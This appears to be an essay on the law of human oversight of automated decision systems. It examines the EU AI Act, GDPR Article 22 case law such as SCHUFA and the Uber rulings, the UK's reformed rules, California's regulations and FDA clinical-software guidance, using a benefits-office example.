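Article 14(4)(d) of the EU AI Act requires that an overseer be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Under Article 14(4)(e), the overseer must also be able to intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

These clauses would rule out a form that accepts only the tool's answer. They offer less help to the caseworker who has four refusals a day to correct but time for only two. The Act does not mention caseloads, rules that require staff to give reasons only when they disagree with the tool, or blame for a wrong override. The best legal argument against such pressures is in Article 26, which requires the deployer to give overseers the necessary authority and support. A person who can't depart from a recommendation without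 missing her target arguably has neither. But the Act defines neither term, and an office could reply that it trained her and gave her a working override button.

Reversing an output also does not by itself undo a decision based on it. Once the caseworker has accepted the recommendation, the refusal is the office's own decision, and it affects the woman's rent and debts. Article 14 does not require the office to trace those effects or send corrections to the housing department and the collection agency, so she has to rely on other law for that.

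The Act requires a stop button, but it does not require staff to be available to take over the tool's work. Even if the provider designs the software to stop safely, only the deployer can make sure that stopping it does not harm the people waiting for money.

### Whether a person has to decide every case

Article 14 requires that people *can* oversee a high-risk system effectively, but it contains no general ban on automatic action. A person who monitors the system and can intervene may be enough. For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) adds that the deployer may not act or decide based on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. This extra rule would make little sense if Article 14 already required human approval of every output.

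The better reading of the Act is that it doesn't require a person to take part in every decision, but may require one where a later reversal would come too late, as it can for a family that has already lost its home. Under the Act, an overseer may disregard an output "in any particular situation", and has no chance to do so if the software sends a refusal letter within a second. But the same clause also lists the power to reverse an output, which a person can use afterwards.

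The obligation can also arise through the provider's instructions. Article 14(3) allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 26 then requires the deployer to use the system according to the instructions. If the provider specifies that a caseworker must decide each refusal before a letter goes out, the benefits office must follow that rule, although it keeps some freedom in how it organises its staff. A provider has reason to write such a rule because it moves work and responsibility to the customer, but a competitor may win the contract by promising that the customer will need fewer staff.

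The biometric rule is an example of what a stricter law could require. Both people who check a match need the necessary competence, training and authority. Under the preamble, one of them may be the person operating the system, and automatically recording the two checks in the log could be enough. Two checks should remove more errors than one. If each person accepted 21% of false matches, as volunteers did at the strictest setting in the study by Edakoth and colleagues, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only about 4%. But two similar faces tend to mislead everybody, so the true figure would be higher.

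The two-person rule does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police looking for a missing child, for example, may not have time to find a second reviewer. But a false match in these settings can lead to an arrest, so the exception removes the check from some of the people who most need it. Article 26 partly makes up for this. When police use biometric identification on recorded material, they may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output.

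Data protection law separately restricts solely automated decisions and can require a human decision where Article 14 of the AI Act does not.

### Monitoring or approval

Baum and Laux prefer a well-prepared person monitoring the system to a careless one approving its outputs, so they would not consider the Act's lack of a general approval rule a failure. The benefits office's figures show when that preference is justified.

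Suppose caseworkers glance at each of the 1,000 refusals recommended every month and catch ten of the 100 wrong ones. Over a year, they correct 120 of 1,200 errors. Suppose instead that refusals go out automatically, and an overseer thoroughly rechecks a random 50 each month. She finds and corrects about five wrong refusals a month. After three months, she notices that several involve incomes that changed during the year, and has the supplier fix that fault. If the fix prevents 24 wrong refusals a month, she will have corrected or prevented about 265 errors by the end of the year, more than twice as many as the caseworkers.

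Caseworkers who read the documents and caught 60 of the 100 would correct 720, although they would also overturn some sound refusals. In this example, monitoring works better than careless sign-off, but not better than careful review. Monitoring leads to a repair that protects future claimants, but most of the people the tool wrongly refused in the first three months never hear from the overseer.

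The argument for monitoring is strongest where mistakes follow a pattern and are easy to undo. It is weak for a refusal that leaves someone unable to pay her rent. An organisation can also misuse the argument by claiming to monitor a system when nobody watches the dashboard. The Act requires *effective* oversight, which should rule out both this and careless sign-offs, but it does not set a detection rate, a sample size or a minimum time per case.

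### How much oversight is enough

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". In the benefits office, a sample check might be enough for automatic approvals, which seldom hurt the claimant. A recommendation to stop the income of a family with children carries more risk, so it should require a person to look at the evidence first. If the tool could stop payments itself, its greater autonomy would require still stronger measures. Context matters too, because the same software is more dangerous when caseworkers have ten minutes per file than when they have an hour.

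Article 14(4) requires providers to enable the abilities it lists "as appropriate and proportionate", so their form can vary between systems. A tool that ranks emergency calls can't stop for a long explanation, but the provider of a pensions tool would find it hard to argue that a few seconds' delay made an explanation disproportionate.

This flexibility is sensible in a law that covers uses as different as exam marking and border control. Its weakness is that the provider makes the first judgment about what is proportionate. For nearly all Annex III uses outside biometrics, the Act also lets the provider assess its own compliance without an outside body. A regulator might look at the result only after complaints. A figure for how often reviewers caught errors in a trial would be firmer evidence for that regulator than the provider's opinion.

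### The deployer's duties

Most of Article 14 binds the provider. The benefits office's duties are mainly in Article 26. Besides choosing competent overseers, the office must monitor the tool in line with the instructions. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend the tool. Where it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. Last year's average income is poor evidence of what someone earns in January, so this duty might have helped the warehouse worker more than the override button did.

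The office must also keep the automatically generated logs that it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Six months would be long enough for the warehouse worker, who sent her bank statements after two months, but too short for Patti Jo Cahoo in Michigan, whose fraud finding came a year after an examiner opened her case. A benefits office should keep its logs until the time for appeals has passed.

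Article 27 also requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. The assessment must cover how they will carry out human oversight. The Commission is taking comments on a draft template for it until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Deployers will have to use the final template and send the results to the supervising authority. The assessment is a natural place for the benefits office to state how many hours of review it has planned and what detection rate it expects. However, Article 27 requires only a description of the oversight, not proof that it works.

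### What the claimant can ask for

Article 26 of the Act requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to the system. Article 86 gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a resulting decision and the main elements of that decision. This right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

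The right to an explanation could do more for the warehouse worker than any safeguard inside the office, because it lets her check the decision with better information than the caseworker had. If the office told her that the tool had averaged €18,000 over twelve months and that the caseworker had relied on the result, she would see the mistake at once, because she knows when she lost her job.

But she gets the explanation only after the refusal, and only if she asks. Few people appeal, and fewer still will know about Article 86. The right covers Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure, so a patient whose doctor used an AI medical device generally can't rely on it. It also doesn't apply where EU or national law restricts it, or where other EU law already provides the same right. An office could also answer a request with a vague phrase such as "income pattern inconsistent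 with eligibility". Courts will have to decide whether that is "meaningful", but an explanation shouldn't count as meaningful if the claimant can't check it against her own documents.

### Fines and dates

A provider that breaks its obligations for high-risk systems, or a deployer that breaks Article 26, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower figure. Firms that give the authorities misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. The €15 million maximum does not cover breaches of Article 86, the right to an explanation, so penalties for refusing one depend on national rules.

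Each member state also decides whether, and to what extent, its public authorities can be fined. This matters because public offices make many consequential decisions. In a country that exempts them from fines, the benefits office might face only an order to correct its practice, while the company that sold it the tool could face both an order and a fine.

None of the high-risk rules apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The law firm Cooley reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules would otherwise have applied to Annex III systems from August 2026.

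Some older tools will have longer to comply. Under the transitional rule that the European Commission describes, a system on the market before a cut-off date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that installed its tool early enough could therefore use it for years before Article 14 applied, and older tools are the most likely to show only a score.

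### The draft standard on human oversight

Article 14 leaves so much open that technical standards will probably determine what most providers do. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. A provider may use another method, but must then show that the method is good enough.

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. They missed the first deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. By late October 2026, European Parliament Research counted one finished harmonised standard, on quality management. The rest were still in development.

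The draft on oversight is prEN 18229-3, and its contents list is public in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards institute. The headings follow the Act closely, with separate entries for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for bringing a system to a safe state. Others cover reaction times, overload, situations in which a person can't technically intervene in real time, and the interpretation of outputs. One entry covers awareness of automation bias and another covers testing for it. Both begin on the same page as the next topic, so the draft covers testing in less than a page. About three pages cover biometric identification, including technical means to prevent the release of unreviewed results.

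The draft groups oversight measures under the headings of retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. None of these headings covers approval before a decision takes effect, though the text below them may. The list is at least consistent with the reading that the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each case. Other headings cover conditions for measures that deployers carry out and limits on the remaining risk. Those sections could stop a provider from answering every design problem with an instruction to train staff, but how strict they are is unclear from the headings alone.

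According to DIN's summary, the draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Laux and Ruschemeier identified the same limitation in the Act itself. A standard for providers can improve the caseworker's screen but is unlikely to determine how many files she gets each day.

Public comments on the draft closed on 7 October 2026, and Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists it as under development. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a temporary fast track that lets them skip the final vote on an AI standard after a positive consultation and leave the comments for the next version. If they use it here, objections to the testing section might not change the first edition. Outsiders also find the process hard to follow. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the standards organisations' work more open (*Commission asked to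 enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Until the standard is ready, providers have to use other guidance. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has issued a practical guide to human oversight that draws on the country's regulatory sandbox, where firms try out the Act's requirements with the authorities' help. ISO/IEC 42105 gives international guidance on overseeing AI systems. Both can help an office draw up procedures, but following them does not create a presumption of compliance. An international standard could create one only if the European standards bodies adopted it and the Official Journal cited it.

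### The three safeguards in the Act

| Safeguard | Legal text | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Articles 12, 13 and 14(4)(a) and (c): logs, instructions, and the ability to understand limits and interpret outputs | Protects the overseer, who may not decide the case; no express duty to show the evidence or the uncertainty of one output |
| Awareness of automation bias, which supports visibility and override | Article 14(4)(b) | Requires awareness, not better decisions; no express duty to test reviewers |
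| Override | Article 14(4)(d) and (e): disregard, override, reverse and stop; Article 26: authority and support | No rule on time, targets or blame; no duty to trace the effects of a wrong decision |
| No automatic trigger | Article 14(5): two people confirm a remote biometric match; Article 26: limits on police use of biometric matches | No general ban; exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum; elsewhere depends on the risk and on the provider's instructions |
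| Explanation to the person affected, which can expose errors the reviewer missed | Article 86 | Comes after the decision and on request; does not cover AI in regulated products |

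## Laws under which human review takes a system out of the rules

The AI Act treats a tool that recommends refusing benefits as high-risk, whoever signs the refusal. By contrast, data protection law in the EU and the United Kingdom, California's privacy rules and American medical device law restrict software that decides alone or that people can't check. An organisation can avoid some or all of these restrictions by giving a person a real part in the decision, so the quality of the review determines whether they apply.

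### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that affects them legally or similarly significantly. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) reads this as a prohibition, so people are protected even if they don't invoke the right. An organisation may automate such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

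The article doesn't specify how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. European regulators addressed this in guidelines last revised in 2018. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that the guidelines require more than a symbolic act. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

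The caseworker with the two-step screen should pass this test, since she judges the documents before she sees the recommendation and can award the benefit. A colleague who sees only "83: refuse" has the authority but not the data. The caseworker with a target of 42 files a day is a harder case, because she has everything she needs except the time to disagree more than twice. The guidelines set no minimum time, but an office that makes disagreement impractical has arguably removed the authority it formally gave her.

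Article 22 also applies to the office's 6,000 automatic approvals a month, which seemed the safest part of the design. It covers any decision with legal effects, favourable or not, and awarding a benefit has legal effects. The approvals therefore need a law that authorises them, even though hardly any of the claimants will complain.

Using software only to select claims for closer review is easier to justify. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that public bodies may select cases by risk without a specific law if a person then meaningfully assesses each one. The public bodies must first examine and address the risk of discrimination, and repeat that examination periodically. The benefits office's tool goes further by recommending an outcome, so the caseworker has to be able to resist that recommendation as well as read the file.

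### When a score is the decision

A company that sells scores can argue that its customers make the decisions, as the German credit agency SCHUFA did in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA uses statistics to predict how likely people are to repay loans. A lender turned down an applicant, whom the court called OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

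OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which sided with SCHUFA. She appealed, and the German court asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU set out three conditions for Article 22: there must be a decision, based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects. The judges gave "decision" a broad meaning that includes calculating someone's creditworthiness, and SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. They found the third condition met because, according to the German court, banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score counts as an automated decision.

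The judges were also concerned that OQ would have a right to an explanation but no way to get one. If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it had reached the score. The bank might have to explain, but it generally wouldn't know.

The weakest part of the ruling is its factual basis. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, notes that the other conditions were more clearly met than the requirement that a score be a decision, and that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. Another agency could dispute that description. The ruling also makes an agency's duties depend on how lenders use its scores, which it doesn't control. If one bank refuses everyone below a cut-off and another treats the same score as one of ten considerations, the score is a decision for the first bank but perhaps not for the second.

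A software company that runs the benefits office's tool on its own computers and sends the office recommendations is in much the same position as SCHUFA. If caseworkers refuse nearly everyone the tool marks "refuse", the company may be making automated decisions about claimants it has never dealt with. An office that runs the tool itself has a better defence, because the same organisation produces the recommendation and decides the claim, and the claimant can ask it for an explanation. But she could still argue that the recommendation had settled her claim before a caseworker looked at it.

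A high rate of agreement should not prove her right, since even reviewer A follows the tool in 895 of 1,000 cases. The office needs to show how reviewer A would have decided without the recommendation, and the two-step screen provides this evidence. If reviewer A's provisional answer was already "refuse" in 850 of those 895 cases, the recommendation changed at most 45 of them. If she had left the field blank until the tool gave its recommendation, the office would have little evidence to give a court.

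### Uber's reviewers

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on whether Uber's internal reviewers had made a difference when four drivers lost their accounts over alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the ruling by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the decision. Internal protocols required these employees to examine other facts besides the software's findings, which on paper is more review than the benefits office provides.

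The court still held that Uber had made solely automated decisions about three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the judges saw no evidence that it had contacted these drivers or heard their side. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, and the court considered this enough to make real human intervention plausible. Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, reports that the judges called the reviews little more than "a purely symbolic act" and overturned the lower court on this point.

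The ruling depended more on evidence than on staffing. Uber could name a procedure and the number of people in it, but could not show what they had done with these three files. The interview was useful evidence because it left a record of someone seeking information the software lacked, although it does not prove that the interviewer listened. For the warehouse worker, though, a five-minute call would have revealed that her job ended in June, and a note of the call would also have helped the office.

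The court ruled the same day on two related cases, one against Uber and one against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Drivers wanted to know how the companies' software matched them with passengers, set fares and estimated the probability that they were committing fraud. The court granted most of these requests. As Metikoš describes the rulings, the companies had to disclose, in general terms, the factors behind a decision and their relative weight, with enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. The companies could not withhold everything by citing trade secrets.

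But the court limited this right to solely automated decisions, so the fourth driver, who got the interview, lost the claim to information as well as the main claim. A person can therefore receive less explanation after a human review than without one. Metikoš criticises this result because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. He prefers the position of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 ordered a company to answer such a request although the decision was not solely automated.

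The warehouse worker would have the same problem if a caseworker really considered her claim. She could not then use the Amsterdam court's reading of the GDPR to find out that the tool had averaged her income. The AI Act's right to an explanation would help her once it applies, since it covers decisions a person makes using a high-risk system's output.

### The 2026 fine

In a separate case, the Dutch authority imposed a larger fine on Uber, of €824,990,000, on 17 August 2026. It is the second-largest fine under the GDPR so far. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights organisation complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, and when it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings.

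The events took place between 2018 and 2022. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that Uber says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually short and that it never automated permanent removals. Uber considers the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, and it plans to appeal. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, notes that the authority found a second breach because Uber failed to tell drivers about the automated decisions, and that the authority considers both breaches to have ended.

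The authority treated even a temporary suspension as a decision with significant effects, because a suspended driver cannot earn through the app. Freezing a benefit claimant's payments during a fraud investigation could hardly be considered less significant. If the appeal courts agree with the authority, a benefits office that lets software freeze payments can't take the system out of the rules by having a person review the case three weeks later.

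Hennis also points out that Article 22 applies to the organisation that decides about a person, whoever built the software, so a company cannot rely on its supplier to provide human involvement. This is right for the company's own decisions, but after the SCHUFA judgment a supplier may have duties of its own if its customers draw strongly on what it sends them.

### A proposal to change Article 22

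In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of a package on data law, separate from the package that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The dispute is about the exception for automated decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. On a strict reading, the exception hardly ever applies, because a bank, for example, could always pay someone to decide. The Commission wanted to make clear that an organisation could use the exception even where a person could have made the decision.

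Businesses welcomed this because it would remove a doubt about automated lending and similar services. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention might become a formality. A strict reading encourages companies to add a human reviewer merely to avoid the question of whether automation is necessary. The Commission's reading would remove that pressure, but it would also let more companies decide automatically and offer human review only to people who complain.

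The member states seem to have been unconvinced by the change to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the first compromise text in the Council, where their governments negotiate, appeared to drop it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on the whole package on 21 October. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The two institutions will then negotiate, and Article 22 remains in force unchanged in the meantime.

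### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom relaxed its version on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced the old Article 22. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling.

The new articles generally allow solely automated decisions, with the strictest limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health data. Article 22B permits these only with explicit consent, or if a contract or law provides a basis and there is also a substantial public interest. For other significant decisions, Article 22C says the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

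A British benefits office could therefore let its tool refuse the warehouse worker's claim automatically, since the claim depends on her income, not her health, if the office had a lawful basis and the safeguards in place. A person would review the refusal only if she asked. At €700 a month, a two-month review would leave her €1,400 short. A disability claim would fall under the stricter rule.

The ICO, the UK regulator, set out what it expects of reviewers in AI guidance that predates the new articles but rests on the same idea. Reviewers should weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. They should be actively involved and have the authority and competence to go against the tool. The ICO also warns that automation bias, or output that staff can't interpret, may turn a supposedly human decision into a solely automated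 one.

This standard excludes the screen that shows only a score. It also makes the experiments on how people use advice relevant to the legal test, because an office could hardly claim that its review was meaningful if its own trial showed caseworkers accepting nearly every planted error. But the guidance, like the European version, gives no figure for time or accuracy, so two offices could reach different conclusions about the same ten-minute review.

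Article 22D lets ministers settle some of these disputes by declaring in regulations whether a particular kind of human involvement counts as meaningful. Ministers could rule out batch approvals, which would give offices a clear rule. They could also declare a brief check sufficient, which would most benefit those running large departments with backlogs.

### The duty to find out

A British official who signs a refusal also has duties under general public law. The most relevant is the Tameside duty to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock described this duty in a 1976 case in which Tameside council disputed a minister's order about its grammar schools.

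The argument for applying this duty to AI recommendations is that when the law gives a decision to an official, her signature makes her the decision-maker, and she can't meet her own duty of inquiry by repeating the tool's conclusion. The warehouse worker's case depends on what she earns in January. A caseworker who sees only "83: refuse" does not know that the tool used the worker's average income over the previous year instead. Reasonable steps would include looking at the employer's letter in the file, and might include learning that the tool is often wrong when income changes.

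The official's duty to make reasonable inquiries would be especially useful once a person is meaningfully involved in a decision, because the claimant then loses the data protection safeguards in Article 22C but the duty still applies. An office that relied on an official's signature to avoid those safeguards would have to accept responsibility under the duty.

The duty to inquire has serious limits, however. Judges generally let the public body decide how far to inquire, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. A department could argue that using a well-tested tool is a reasonable way to inquire, just as officials rely on summaries from junior staff. That argument is fairly strong for a calculation the department has checked on thousands of claims, but weak if the department knows the tool makes a particular mistake and hasn't told its caseworkers.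 The duty also applies only to public bodies. And where Parliament has authorised a computer to make the decision, as social security law does for many British benefits, there may be no official whose inquiry a court could examine.

A related case shows that judges may find a human check insufficient. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered face recognition by South Wales Police, whose officers reviewed each match before approaching anyone. The court called that review an important safeguard but held that the force still had to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. That duty arose under equality law and was not the Tameside duty, but the same reasoning would make it difficult for an office to justify relying on caseworkers to review each recommendation if nobody had examined the tool.

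### California's three conditions

California's privacy regulations include the human reviewer's task in their definition of automated decision technology. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the related duties.

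For involvement to count, the person must meet three conditions:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If nobody does this review, the business generally has to notify people before using the technology, tell them on request how it reached a decision about them, and let them opt out. In some cases it doesn't have to offer the opt-out, for example if it lets people appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. Significant decisions include those about loans, housing, education, jobs and health care.

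The rules apply to businesses, so they don't cover a public benefits office, but they can apply to a lender with the same software. A loan officer who sees "83: decline" and clicks "accept" fails the second condition because she has analysed at most the score. If she knows what the 83 means, reads the applicant's payslips and can approve the loan, her use of the software falls outside the definition, and the lender no longer owes the applicant the notice, the explanation or the opt-out under these rules.

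Rankings are harder to take outside the definition. If a recruiter reads only the first 40 of 400 ranked applications, the employer could argue that she made every decision because she chose where to stop. But nobody reviewed the output for the other 360 applicants together with other relevant information, so the better reading is that the software rejected them. The employer would then owe them notice and access, although it might not have to offer an opt-out if it used the tool only to assess how well people could do the job and the tool worked without unlawful discrimination.

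California's test is easier to apply than one based on whether human involvement was meaningful. An inspector can ask a loan officer to explain a score, check which documents she opened and find out whether she has ever changed an outcome. An earlier, broader draft also covered software whose output was a key factor in a human decision, which would have included much ordinary decision support. Removing that clause spared businesses extra duties when people were really deciding, but it also gave businesses much more to gain from having a qualifying reviewer.

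None of the three conditions concerns results, so reviewer B could satisfy them all, although she leaves more errors than the tool would alone.

### Clinical software in the United States

American medical device law applies a related idea to software for clinicians, but the test is what the software lets them do rather than what they actually do. Under a 2016 law, some decision-support software is not a medical device, so its maker doesn't need the FDA's permission to sell it. The FDA explained its current interpretation in guidance issued in January 2026.

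The software has to meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart rhythm. It must work with medical information about a patient or other medical knowledge, such as guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

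Suppose an American clinic wanted to use a tool like AI Consult, the Nairobi assistant that comments on clinicians' notes. The tool reads text and advises professionals, so the fourth condition would probably decide its status. An alert that no temperature was recorded for a child with fever is easy to review, because the clinician can check the notes and take the temperature. A suggestion that the child has a rare infection needs more explanation. The FDA recommends that the maker explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data its developers used and how well it performed in testing. It also recommends that the software point out missing or unusual patient information.

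The chest X-ray models in the study by Jabbour and colleagues would remain medical devices however well their outputs were explained, because they analyse images. The heart-sound classifier that misled physicians in the trial by Schlicker and colleagues would also remain a medical device. This boundary is sensible because a clinician can compare a written recommendation with the patient's notes, but often can't reconstruct what a model detected in an image.

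A doctor who has seconds to act can't independently review a recommendation, so software for emergencies is unlikely to meet the fourth condition even if its explanation is excellent. The FDA has become more lenient about software that gives a single answer. Its 2022 guidance treated giving a specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a reason to regulate the software, partly because of automation bias. Under the 2026 version, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

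Supporters of the change can argue that the old rule encouraged makers to list wrong drugs beside the right one to stay unregulated, which doesn't help doctors. But someone has to judge that only one option is appropriate. If the software makes that judgment wrongly, showing a single answer gives the clinician less reason to look for another.

The larger difficulty is that the test depends on what the maker intends and provides. A company's software may still qualify if it supplies a full explanation that a busy doctor never opens. The experiments on explanations give little reason to assume that clinicians will catch errors just because the software displays its reasons. An opportunity for independent review is useful, particularly if the patient's notes are next to the recommendation, but it is weaker evidence of oversight than traces of an actual review, which the Amsterdam court looked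 for in Uber's files.

### What it pays an organisation to do

Each of these laws gives an organisation a reason to use a human reviewer that is unrelated to catching errors. The benefits office can compare three ways of handling its 1,000 recommended refusals a month. The figures assume that the 15-minute review performs as well as reviewer A, and that 5% of refused claimants ask for a person when the office automates the refusals openly.

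| | Staff time a month | Wrong refusals corrected, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-second sign-off | About 3 hours | 0 |
| Open automation, with an hour's review for the 50 people who ask | 50 hours | 5 |
| Review of every file for 15 minutes | 250 hours | 60 |

If regulators accepted the sign-off as human involvement, choosing it over careful review would save the office 247 hours a month and let it avoid the duties that come with automation. This would be the worst arrangement for claimants, because they would also believe somebody had considered their case. Open automation would be slightly better for them, and could be much better if the refusal letter showed the calculation. If half of the people wrongly refused recognised the mistake and asked for a review, the office could correct up to 50 errors in perhaps 100 hours.

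Under a strict test, where only the 15-minute review counts, an office covered by the EU's Article 22 has to pay for the 250 hours if no law authorises automated refusals. This is the best argument for making an exemption depend on human involvement, because the organisation gets something it wants in return for a review that helps people. The Uber rulings and California's three conditions both favour a strict test, since a job title is not enough to prove human involvement under either.

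Enforcement is difficult because a claimant cannot easily find out whether anyone read her file. The French drivers complained in 2020, and the fine came in 2026. A company that expects a penalty to take six years, and may never face one, may decide that nominal review is worth the risk.

The SCHUFA judgment gives companies less reason to leave the final decision to a customer who nearly always follows their score, because doing so doesn't by itself take them outside the rules. It may also discourage useful advice. An agency with an excellent score has no obvious way to keep lenders from relying on it heavily, other than making the score worse, which would help nobody.

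Lawmakers could also grant the rights to an explanation and an appeal whether or not a person reviewed the decision. These rights cost relatively little to provide, and the warehouse worker needs both whether software or a tired caseworker made the mistake. An office would then gain less by pretending that a person had decided. Lawmakers could reserve the exemption from the ban on automated decisions for organisations that keep evidence of their reviews, such as the reviewer's provisional answer, the documents the reviewer opened and the results of regular tests with known errors. Uber had written protocols for its reviewers but lost on three of the four drivers because it had no such evidence.
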